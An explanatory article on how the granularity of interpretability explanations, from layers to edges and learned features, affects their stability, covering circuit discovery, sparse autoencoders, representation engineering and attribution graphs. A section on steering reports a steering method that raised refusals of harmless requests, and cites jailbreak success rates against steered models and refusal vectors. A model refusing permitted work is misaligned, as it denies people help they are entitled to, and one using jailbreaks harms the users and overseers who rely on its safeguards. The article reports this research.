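# Explanation Granularity and Stability in Interpretability Methods

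## Units of explanation and the meanings of stability

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs. An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns an explanation, which might be a score for each word of a prompt or a list of the internal parts that produce some behaviour. The granularity of an explanation is the size of the units it describes. These range from coarse (large and few, like the layers of a network) to fine (small and many, like the individual connections between its parts).

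The stability of an explanation is how little it changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the phrasing of a prompt or the random seed of a training run. An explanation that a second analyst cannot reproduce is a poor basis for trusting or distrusting a model. Fine-grained explanations have done badly in several recent tests, which raises the question of whether larger units would be more stable and what an analyst would lose by using them. Much of the evidence dates from 2026, and most of it comes from small models, usually GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny compared with current systems.

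### From the whole model to a single edge

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and the model predicts the next token from the final layer's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a token's vector as it moves through the layers, called the residual stream, as a shared channel. Parts of each layer read from the stream, compute something, and add the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier parts have added. This is convenient for an analyst because each part's contribution is a separate term.

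Attention heads and MLP blocks write to the stream, and "component" here means one head or one whole MLP block. Heads move information between positions in the text. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. Each number in the expanded list is a neuron.

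Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a single neuron is often a poor unit of explanation. One proposed reason, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. If that is right, the meaningful small unit is a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. A learned feature is such a direction, found using a second network.

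Edges are the connections along which one component reads the output of another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 of them in one standard graph of GPT-2 small, a number that follows from the architecture. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer b can read from 1 + 13b sources: the starting vector, plus 12 heads and one MLP block for every earlier layer. The head reads each source through three separate inputs, the query, the key and the value, which makes three edges per source. The MLP block in layer b reads from the same sources and from the 12 heads of its own layer, and the model's output reads from all 157 sources. Across all layers, that makes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

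| Unit | What it is | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Everything between prompt and prediction | 1 |
| Layer | One round of attention heads followed by an MLP block | 12 |
| Component | An attention head or a whole MLP block | 156 (144 heads, 12 blocks) |
| Edge | A connection from one component's output to another's input | 32,491 |
| Neuron | A single hidden unit inside an MLP block | 36,864 |
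| Learned feature | A direction that a second network finds in the activations | The analyst decides; 16,384 for one layer is typical |

Smaller units do not always fit inside larger ones. A learned feature can spread over every dimension of the residual stream, and an edge belongs to two components. Learned features also differ from the other units because researchers choose how many there are, whereas the number of heads in GPT-2 small is already fixed when they analyze the model.

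### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features drawn from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a fairly typical one at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in the dictionary. It takes in an activation vector h and does two things:

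z = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ, which in this SAE keeps the 64 largest results at each token and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is a list of 16,384 strengths. The decoder then multiplies z by a matrix D and adds an offset c to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce the squared error between h and ĥ. Older SAEs keep z sparse with a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

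Each column of D is one learned feature. To interpret a feature, an analyst looks for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features describe a computation rather than a state.

The SAE training objective rewards good reconstruction from few features and has no term for whether those features are meaningful. More than one dictionary may meet this objective about equally well, which is why SAE researchers worry that retraining could produce a different one.

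### Ablation and patching

Ablation tests whether a unit matters by removing or replacing its activation and measuring how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this choice alone can change which units look important.

Activation patching is the version that chooses the replacement value most carefully, and it takes three runs. Suppose the prompt is "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right continuation is "Ann". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and much of the evidence on stability comes from it. In the clean run, the analyst feeds in the prompt and stores every activation. In the corrupt run, Ann passes the salt instead, so the right answer becomes "Tom". In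 the patched run, the analyst reuses the clean prompt but overwrites one unit's activation with its value from the corrupt run, then lets the computation continue. If the model's preference for "Ann" collapses, that unit was necessary. Restoring a clean value inside the corrupt run tests whether the unit is sufficient to bring back "Ann".

The same operation works on an edge, by changing what one component passes to one later component. But GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and running the model separately to patch each one is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupt activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that edge. The analyst averages these scores over a set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The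 result is a circuit, a small set of units or connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour.

### Faithfulness and informativeness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that language researchers often conflate the two.

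*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures a circuit's faithfulness as a ratio. If going from the corrupt prompt to the clean one raises the full model's preference for the right answer by 0.60, but by only 0.54 when every edge outside the circuit is held at its corrupt value, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. The ratio can take extreme values when the full model's shift is close to zero, and on one prompt Wu and colleagues saw a circuit miss the ideal value of 1 by about 20.

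The granularity of the test matters too. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of isolating a circuit in five Pythia models (open language models, here with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). One keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected. The other keeps every outgoing edge of any component where a selected edge starts, and it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A fine-grained explanation can therefore pass a coarse test but fail when only its selected edges are kept.

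Infidelity is the corresponding measure for attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The analyst perturbs the input, uses the scores to predict how much the output will change, and averages the squared error of those predictions.

An explanation's informativeness is the number of rival accounts of the model it rules out. Picking out one layer of GPT-2 small eliminates 11 alternatives, while picking out one edge eliminates 32,490. Choosing a layer provides 3.6 bits of information, a component 7.3, and an edge 15. These figures give only a rough idea of how much information an analyst loses by switching to larger units, since they treat all alternatives as equally likely and a real circuit contains many edges. An explanation can also be faithful without ruling out its rivals. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and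 Peyrard, 2025) cites earlier work in which several incompatible circuits passed the same tests equally well.

Stability alone does not make an explanation useful. The explanation "the whole model produces this behaviour" stays the same under any prompt, analyst or seed. It is also perfectly faithful, because the full graph scores exactly 1 on the ratio above, but it is uninformative because it rules nothing out. An attribution method that gives every word the same score on every input is equally stable and uninformative, and it is also unfaithful.

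This can happen by accident in real studies. Mahale converted circuits into short statements of the kind a company might file with a regulator, describing which layers contributed most (early, middle or late) and how widely the computation was spread. As a control, Mahale built circuits from random edges. Those with 1,000 edges or more touched all 156 components, so they always yielded the same statement. Circuits from real discovery methods also yielded a single statement once they reached 5,000 edges.

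### Five kinds of stability

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that the literature on explanations has no settled vocabulary, so that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity. It helps to identify what the tester changed in each case. Five kinds of change are common, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Most of the numbers here are overlaps, measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of units two explanations share divided by the number of distinct units in the two combined. Identical explanations score 1, and explanations with no units in common score 0.

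One test of an explanation's stability is whether it changes when the input changes slightly. For attributions, the standard measure is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input moves within a small radius. For circuits, the tester paraphrases the prompts. Méloux and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and found a mean overlap of 0.80 between circuits. Wu and colleagues found much less stability in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or a plural verb. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups barely overlapped. However, Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over a dataset and did not paraphrase the agreement task. An averaged circuit may well stay stable while the circuits for individual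 prompts differ, so the two results may not conflict.

**The sample of examples.** The tester keeps the task and wording style fixed and draws a new batch of prompts. Méloux and colleagues built 100 resampled datasets for each setting and found a mean circuit overlap of 0.56, well below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When they measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Fast gradient estimates increased the variation, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

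**The analyst's settings.** Two competent people can choose different replacement values, scoring rules or cut-offs. Méloux and colleagues report overlaps as low as 0.07 and 0.09 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when only such settings change. These figures deserve some caution because the circuits were tiny. Judging by the reported sizes, 0.07 is one shared edge out of 14 and 0.09 is three out of 35, so a couple of borderline edges would change either number a lot. Mahale's far larger grid covers 15,840 combinations of settings for one model and one task. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges.

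**The seed of the explaining tool.** An SAE starts from random weights, so an analyst can retrain it with a different seed on the same activations and check whether the same features appear. Gerasimov and colleagues define a feature's stability as the probability that a close match appears in an independently trained SAE. In Mahale's grid, "seed" refers instead to the choice of prompts in the sample, so varying it tests the effect of sampling, not of a tool's initialisation.

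The most demanding test of stability is to retrain the model from a different random seed. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs and five of each of their GPT-2-small designs. Head 3 in one copy has no reason to correspond to head 3 in another, so they matched each head to the one in the same layer of the other copy with the most similar attention pattern. In one 8-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream was comparatively stable. The 0.70 may slightly overstate the middle layers' stability, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero, and choosing the best match raises the score further. Stability also depends on what counts as the same head, since the claim that a model has a certain kind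 of head can survive retraining even if the head's position changes. In retrained Pythia models, according to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the preceding token tended to appear at about the same point in training, roughly 1,000 steps in, but in varying positions.

An unstable result does not always mean the method is bad. If only the analyst's settings or the SAE's seed changed, the model is the same, so any disagreement comes from the tools. Retraining produces a different model, and a faithful explanation should differ wherever the model does. Changing the prompt's wording is an intermediate case, because the model stays the same but may process the prompt differently. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates. If so, an explanation that ignored the wording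 would be more stable but less accurate.

### Overlap, and overlap by chance

When two circuits of equal size partly overlap, their Jaccard index is lower than the fraction of each circuit's edges found in the other. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 100 of them score 100/300, or 0.33, and they must share 178 to reach 0.8. For circuits of that size, the mean of 0.56 under resampling corresponds to about 144 shared edges.

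It also penalizes differences in size. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit scores 0.001, even though the two do not conflict. Given the circuit sizes in Mahale's study, about 18% of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, so some of the near-total disagreement behind the 4% figure reflects how many edges each analyst kept rather than where they looked.

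The more serious problem for comparing granularities runs the other way, because random sets overlap too. Draw two random sets of k units from a total of N. On average they share k²/N units, and between them they contain 2k − k²/N. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance overlap of about

k / (2N − k)

Two random circuits of 200 edges, drawn from 32,491, share about one edge on average, giving an overlap (intersection over union) of about 200/64,782, or 0.003. Two random circuits of 78 components, drawn from 156, share 39 on average, giving an overlap of about 78/234, or 0.33. A component-level study could therefore report an overlap of one third even if its circuits agreed no more than random ones would.

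The chance level depends on the fraction of units that the explanation includes, so half of 32,491 edges would also give 0.33. In practice, coarse explanations include larger fractions, since a modest number of edges already touches most of the components. Mahale's random circuits are the extreme case. Two random draws of 1,000 edges overlap by about 0.016 when the analyst counts edges, but the same draws overlap completely when the analyst counts the components they touch.

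Researchers in medical statistics ran into this years ago, when they wanted to know whether a model picks out the same patient variables on resampled data. Most similarity indices favour large subsets, according to *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* (2017). One remedy is the consistency index, which appears beside the Jaccard index in *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014). For two sets of k units that share r, it equals

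(rN − k²) / (k(N − k))

and it is zero when the sets share exactly what chance predicts. Take two circuits of 78 components that share 60, and two circuits of 200 edges that share 154. Both pairs have a Jaccard index of about 0.63. After the correction, the component circuits score 0.54 and the edge circuits 0.77, so on equal raw overlap the finer explanation is the more stable of the two.

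## The case for coarse units

Supporters of coarse units argue that a large neural network is a complex system, and that scientists usually understand such systems from the top down. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) uses these comparisons to criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into neurons and circuits.

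### Explaining from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott's central argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a description that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the explanation to leave out the edge cases, where many of the risks are.

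This counts against every short explanation, including coarse ones. A statement about 12 layers is shorter than one about 32,491 edges and probably omits more. But Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to pick a safety property, find how the network represents it, and then measure and adjust that representation directly. They are not proposing a better summary of the whole model, and their approach does not require a complete account of the mechanism.

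They also point to a poor track record. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to track a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a second dataset. A 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find the parts behind one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers said they were giving SAEs lower priority, after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. But some of the failures they cite have little to do with small units. Saliency maps, for instance, score parts of the input, and they failed because they barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network.

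Hendrycks and Hiscott take a positive principle from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who advised scientists to "operate at the level of most invariances". An invariance is something that stays the same while other things change, so the advice amounts to choosing units for their stability from the start.

### Representation engineering

Hendrycks had already helped develop an alternative in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which applies a distinction from neuroscience to language models. The Sherringtonian view explains thinking by the connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across a population of neurons. Zou and colleagues classify mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and present representation engineering as its Hopfieldian counterpart. They grant that one could in principle derive representations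 from neurons, just as one could understand a computer program from its assembly code, but they doubt that this is the useful level of explanation.

Their basic method finds a direction in activation space for a chosen property, such as honesty. The analyst first writes pairs of prompts that differ in that property, for example by telling the model to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. The analyst then runs the model and stores an activation vector for each prompt, h⁺ and h⁻. The last step is to compute the differences and find the main axis along which they vary:

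dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

v = first principal component of the dᵢ

score(x) = h(x) · v

In practice the analyst flips the sign of every second difference, because principal component analysis subtracts the average, which would otherwise remove much of the axis the analyst is looking for. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The analyst can use the resulting vector v to read the property from new activations and to change it. Adding a multiple of v to h should make the model more honest, while subtracting the part of h that lies along v should remove the property.

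Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32.3% when scored by the answer they rated most likely. Reading the direction instead gave 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7%, depending on which of three small sets of examples was used to find it. Zou and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth. This evidence is indirect because two different directions can classify the same questions about equally well.

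Other results in the same paper show that a direction can be unstable too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy with one set of examples was 54.2% at the layer chosen on a validation set and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test. With another set, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 trials. An analyst who explains a model through directions still has to choose the examples and the layer, and both choices affect the result.

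### What researchers have built since

The programme grew quickly. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers, most of them from the preceding year. The best-known result is probably the refusal vector, the average difference between a model's activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Changing activations along this direction can strongly affect whether a model refuses, according to Barez and colleagues, although the direction's construction and meaning vary between models. Other researchers have looked for larger structures, such as the internal rankings of outcomes that *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes as emergent utility representations. The circuit breakers method trains a model so that its activations on harmful responses move away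 from their original values. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the method's success depends largely on a pre-built dataset.

Steering, which means changing behaviour by altering activations, has a mixed record. Wehner and colleagues pooled published comparisons and concluded that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found otherwise in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, which gave the methods matched training data on three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A role-play jailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time against the unmodified models, 40.7% with a fixed steering vector, and 30.8% with a more elaborate steering method. Ordinary preference training, which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the rate to 2.7%. Reading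 activations worked better than steering them, as probes came close to specialised text monitors and took much less compute to run.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers run the tests. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that measured steering effects depend on the protocol. A fixed direction may also be too simple for some tasks. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's activations sometimes have to follow a curved path, which no single vector can describe.

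### Small parts are exchangeable

Three general arguments support coarse units, whether or not those units are directions. One starts from the observation that networks can swap their parts:

1. Small parts can trade roles or drop out while the model's behaviour stays the same.
2. An explanation of that behaviour should not change when only such details change.
3. The explanation should therefore describe a larger unit that survives the exchange.

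Zou and colleagues cite experiments in which removing whole layers from image-recognition networks did surprisingly little damage, and similar findings in language models. These results are weak support for using layers as units, because they suggest that layers are exchangeable too. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was stable in their retraining experiments, which fits the argument better. However, they used different measures for the residual stream and attention heads. The residual stream measure ignores rotations, which may have made the stream look more stable by comparison.

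A recent result complicates the argument further by showing that smaller parts are not always more exchangeable. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. Accuracy was 99.0% after 2,000 steps and 94.8% at the end. Two attention heads controlled the behaviour early on and a different head did so later, much as one would expect from the argument. The neurons, which are smaller, changed less. At step 18,000, 21 neurons were enough to account for at least half of the effect, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. The model has 131,072 such neurons, so chance cannot explain the overlap. These comparisons are within a single training run, and neurons may well differ more between seeds.

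The argument also assumes that behaviour stays the same, even on rare inputs. Two sets of parts that produce the same behaviour on every test prompt could still behave differently on an unusual one. Someone who relies on coarse units cannot tell which part produced a particular failure, and so which part to repair.

### Errors can cancel

The second argument comes from statistics:

1. The effect of a large unit is the sum of the effects of its parts.
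2. Errors in measuring the parts are partly independent, so some are too high and others too low.
3. The errors therefore partly cancel, and the total is proportionally more accurate than a typical part.

If 100 parts have equal effects that add up, and each measurement is typically off by 100% with independent errors, the total is typically off by only 10%. It is plausible that effects add because the residual stream is a sum. But later layers process that sum nonlinearly, so the combined effect of two parts on the output may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

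Independence is harder to defend. A small set of prompts may happen to share some superficial feature, and the main axis of variation may then capture that feature instead of the intended property. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of runs can do much worse than average for this reason. Adding more measurements does not reduce a bias that they all share.

Real effects can cancel as well. If one head pushes strongly towards refusing a request and another pushes equally hard towards answering it, their effects sum to zero, and a layer-level explanation does not show the conflict, which for some safety questions may be the most important fact about the model.

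### People can check only so much

The third argument is about the people and institutions that have to rely on an explanation:

1. A regulator or safety team can depend on an explanation only if someone other than its author can check it.
2. Each claim takes time to check, and fine explanations contain far more claims.
3. Explanations meant for such decisions should therefore make a few large claims.

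Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per claim. Reviewing one claim for each layer of GPT-2 small would take two hours, while reviewing one for each edge would take about 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Reviewing a current model edge by edge would take far longer.

The calculation assumes that people do the checking and that a large claim is as easy to check as a small one. Software could do much of the checking, and Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability among the field's six main research orientations. A claim that one head reads another's output has a fairly clear test, but testing a claim that a model represents honesty requires agreement on what counts as honesty. Some large claims are easy to confirm only because almost anything would satisfy them, like the statements that Mahale's random circuits produced.

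Defenders generally accept that coarse units lose detail in exchange for explanations that apply more widely. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the hope that coarse models will make robust predictions in unfamiliar conditions, though with limited scope. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* describes a similar tradeoff in brain research, where abstract models cannot predict low-level details but may hold regardless of them. Zou and colleagues also want to keep studying the lower levels, and call for research from both ends that eventually meets.

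### Whether a large unit can have one purpose

The main objection to coarse units is that a large unit may do several unrelated jobs. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers to handle grammar, names and everything else it can do. The claim that layer 7 matters for some behaviour could be stable and faithful yet reveal little about what the layer contributes. Ablating the layer would probably also damage other abilities.

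Supporters of representation engineering can reply that a large unit may still represent a single property. Suppose that a model represents one property as a + b and another as a − b, where a and b are the activations of two neurons. Each neuron contributes to both properties, but raising both activations by 1 increases the sum by 2 and leaves the difference unchanged. An analyst can therefore adjust the first property without affecting the second by moving the activations along this direction. The same can hold for a direction spread over thousands of neurons.

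This works perfectly only if the directions are at right angles. The library of personality vectors in *PERSONA* (2026) aims for this, with vectors for the opposite poles of five traits. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the model represents more concepts than that, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, some of them must interfere. The reply also assumes that a straight direction can separate examples with a property from examples without it, which *DISCO* (2025) identifies as a common motivation for steering vectors.

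Researchers have to test whether a particular direction has a single purpose. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds a trait's vector at layer 20 and compares how strongly another model rates the responses as expressing the trait, how far the activations lie along the vector, and what the steered model does in a game, such as how much money it shares. If a "generosity" vector changed the wording of the answers but not the amount shared, its name would be misleading. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once, or work through an unintended pathway. The more elaborate steering method that Guan and colleagues tested had side effects of this kind, raising refusals of harmless requests from 20.5% to 28.1% and lowering scores on a general knowledge test from 65.9% to 61.6%.

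A direction is coarse in that it spans the whole width of a layer, but fine in that it represents one property. An SAE's learned features can span a layer too, and Wehner and colleagues count unsupervised feature learning among the methods of representation engineering. If an honesty vector turns out to be more or less stable than a learned feature, width cannot explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from how analysts find them. They derive the honesty vector from prompts that contrast one chosen property, while an SAE learns thousands of features at once without anyone specifying what they should mean.

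## The case for fine units

An analyst who builds an honesty vector has to think of honesty first. Supporters of fine units want methods that can also find things nobody thought to look for, and they doubt that studying whole heads or layers will reveal them. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) look for smaller units because large components perform too many unrelated functions.

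### Three concepts in two dimensions

Neurons often have the same problem, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Connections between such neurons are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

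The superposition hypothesis attributes this to concepts with overlapping directions. Suppose a network has to store three concepts, A, B and C, in two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active concepts as the sum of their directions. It reads a concept back by taking the dot product of that sum with the concept's direction and setting negative results to zero.

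| Active concepts | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single active concept perfectly and two at half strength, but all three cancel out, so it is useful only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is independently active on 5% of inputs, about 5% of the inputs with any active concept have more than one, compared with 57% if each is active on half of inputs.

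In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When all five concepts were always present, a network stored only the two most important. It stored four when each concept was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged in a pentagon, at 90%. Real networks have room for far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

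If the two stored numbers are treated as neurons, the second is positive for B and negative for C. Setting it to zero leaves A intact but turns a stored B into (−0.5, 0), which reads back as B and C at a quarter strength each. An analyst who ablates this neuron learns that it matters for B and C but cannot separate the two. An analyst who ablates the whole layer loses all three concepts and learns even less. Only an account in terms of the three directions separates their functions.

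It is harder to establish that real language models work this way. Polysemantic neurons are not proof, since *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which training penalties or noise produced them even when there were enough dimensions. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a fairly realistic test in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a 5-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block but only 8 active at a time. Each of the 20 neurons they inspected by hand responded to a specific concept. They then trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these blocks. Each neuron in the smaller block drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and one neuron in the smaller block responded to both body parts and expressions of time. So compression does produce polysemantic neurons, but Korznikov and colleagues did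 the compressing themselves, and the experiment cannot show that ordinary training does the same.

### The circuits programme

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, often a single neuron. They compared the approach to the microscope, which gave biologists a sharper picture of animals and a new object of study, the cell.

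Their best evidence for the first two claims came from neurons that detect curves. Images optimised to activate these neurons contained curves. When the researchers rotated an image, activity passed from one detector to the one for the next orientation. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original. This last test is demanding because a mistaken account would probably have produced a detector that did not work.

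The evidence for the third claim, the universality hypothesis, was much weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other vision networks but called this evidence anecdotal. They thought circuits research could continue even if the claim were false, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

The strong form of universality is the claim that different models learn the same features and circuits, while the weak form is the claim that they learn the same kind of algorithm but fill in the details differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, compared the two by training small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. Adding hours on a clock is a simple case. A network can represent hour *a* as a rotation by 30*ka* degrees, for some whole number *k*, and add two hours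 by combining their rotations. With *k* = 1, three o'clock is 90 degrees and four o'clock is 120, which add up to 210, the angle for seven o'clock. With *k* = 5, the angles are 90 and 240, which add up to 330, the angle for seven o'clock at that value of *k*.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks shared a general version of this algorithm, but that the specific representations (the value of k, in the clock example) varied with the seed. This supports weak rather than strong universality. The statement "the network adds by combining rotations" could therefore remain true after retraining with a new seed, even if "the network uses k = 5" does not.

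In language models, even the algorithm may recur only within a model family. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Its score approaches 1 when a model's activations resemble another model's as closely as they resemble those of altered copies of itself. The score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Because it compares whole representations, a high score does not show that the same neurons or learned features recur.

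### Attribution graphs

Defenders of fine units can now cite work on a commercial model as well as on toy networks and curve detectors. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to trace circuits of learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda warn in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing such features through an MLP block can produce unmanageably large circuits. A transcoder replaces the block's computation, so the analyst doesn't have to trace features through the original block.

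The result is an attribution graph, which describes how the model arrived at one output on one prompt. The method has four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs from that layer onwards.
2. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, add a correction for whatever it gets wrong, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The direct effects of features on one another are then linear.
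3. Draw an edge between two features with a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the weight of the path to the second.
4. Remove the features and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph contained one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit changed but the tens digit did not. A statement about which layers matter for addition would not have distinguished these paths. The answer 98 suggests that the model had added 9 to itself, but by the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, and the model answered 91.

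With the correction in step 2, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly by construction, so a matching output is no evidence of faithfulness. Without the correction, the largest transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original model about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by perturbing features in the original model. The graphs predicted the effects reasonably accurately one layer later but much less accurately many layers later.

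The graphs also leave out why the model attends where it does. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the step in which an attention head picks out that word because it followed "Aunt". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) credits a later extension by Kamath and colleagues with some progress on attention, but says that the extension does not usually yield simple circuits. Anthropic has open-sourced its circuit-finding tools, and a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) has replicated and extended the work.

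### Readers make the graphs coarser again

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many for anyone to take in. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group features by hand into what they call supernodes. In one example, the model has to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the three become one supernode. The researchers also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

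Grouping is necessary partly because the learned features are so specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

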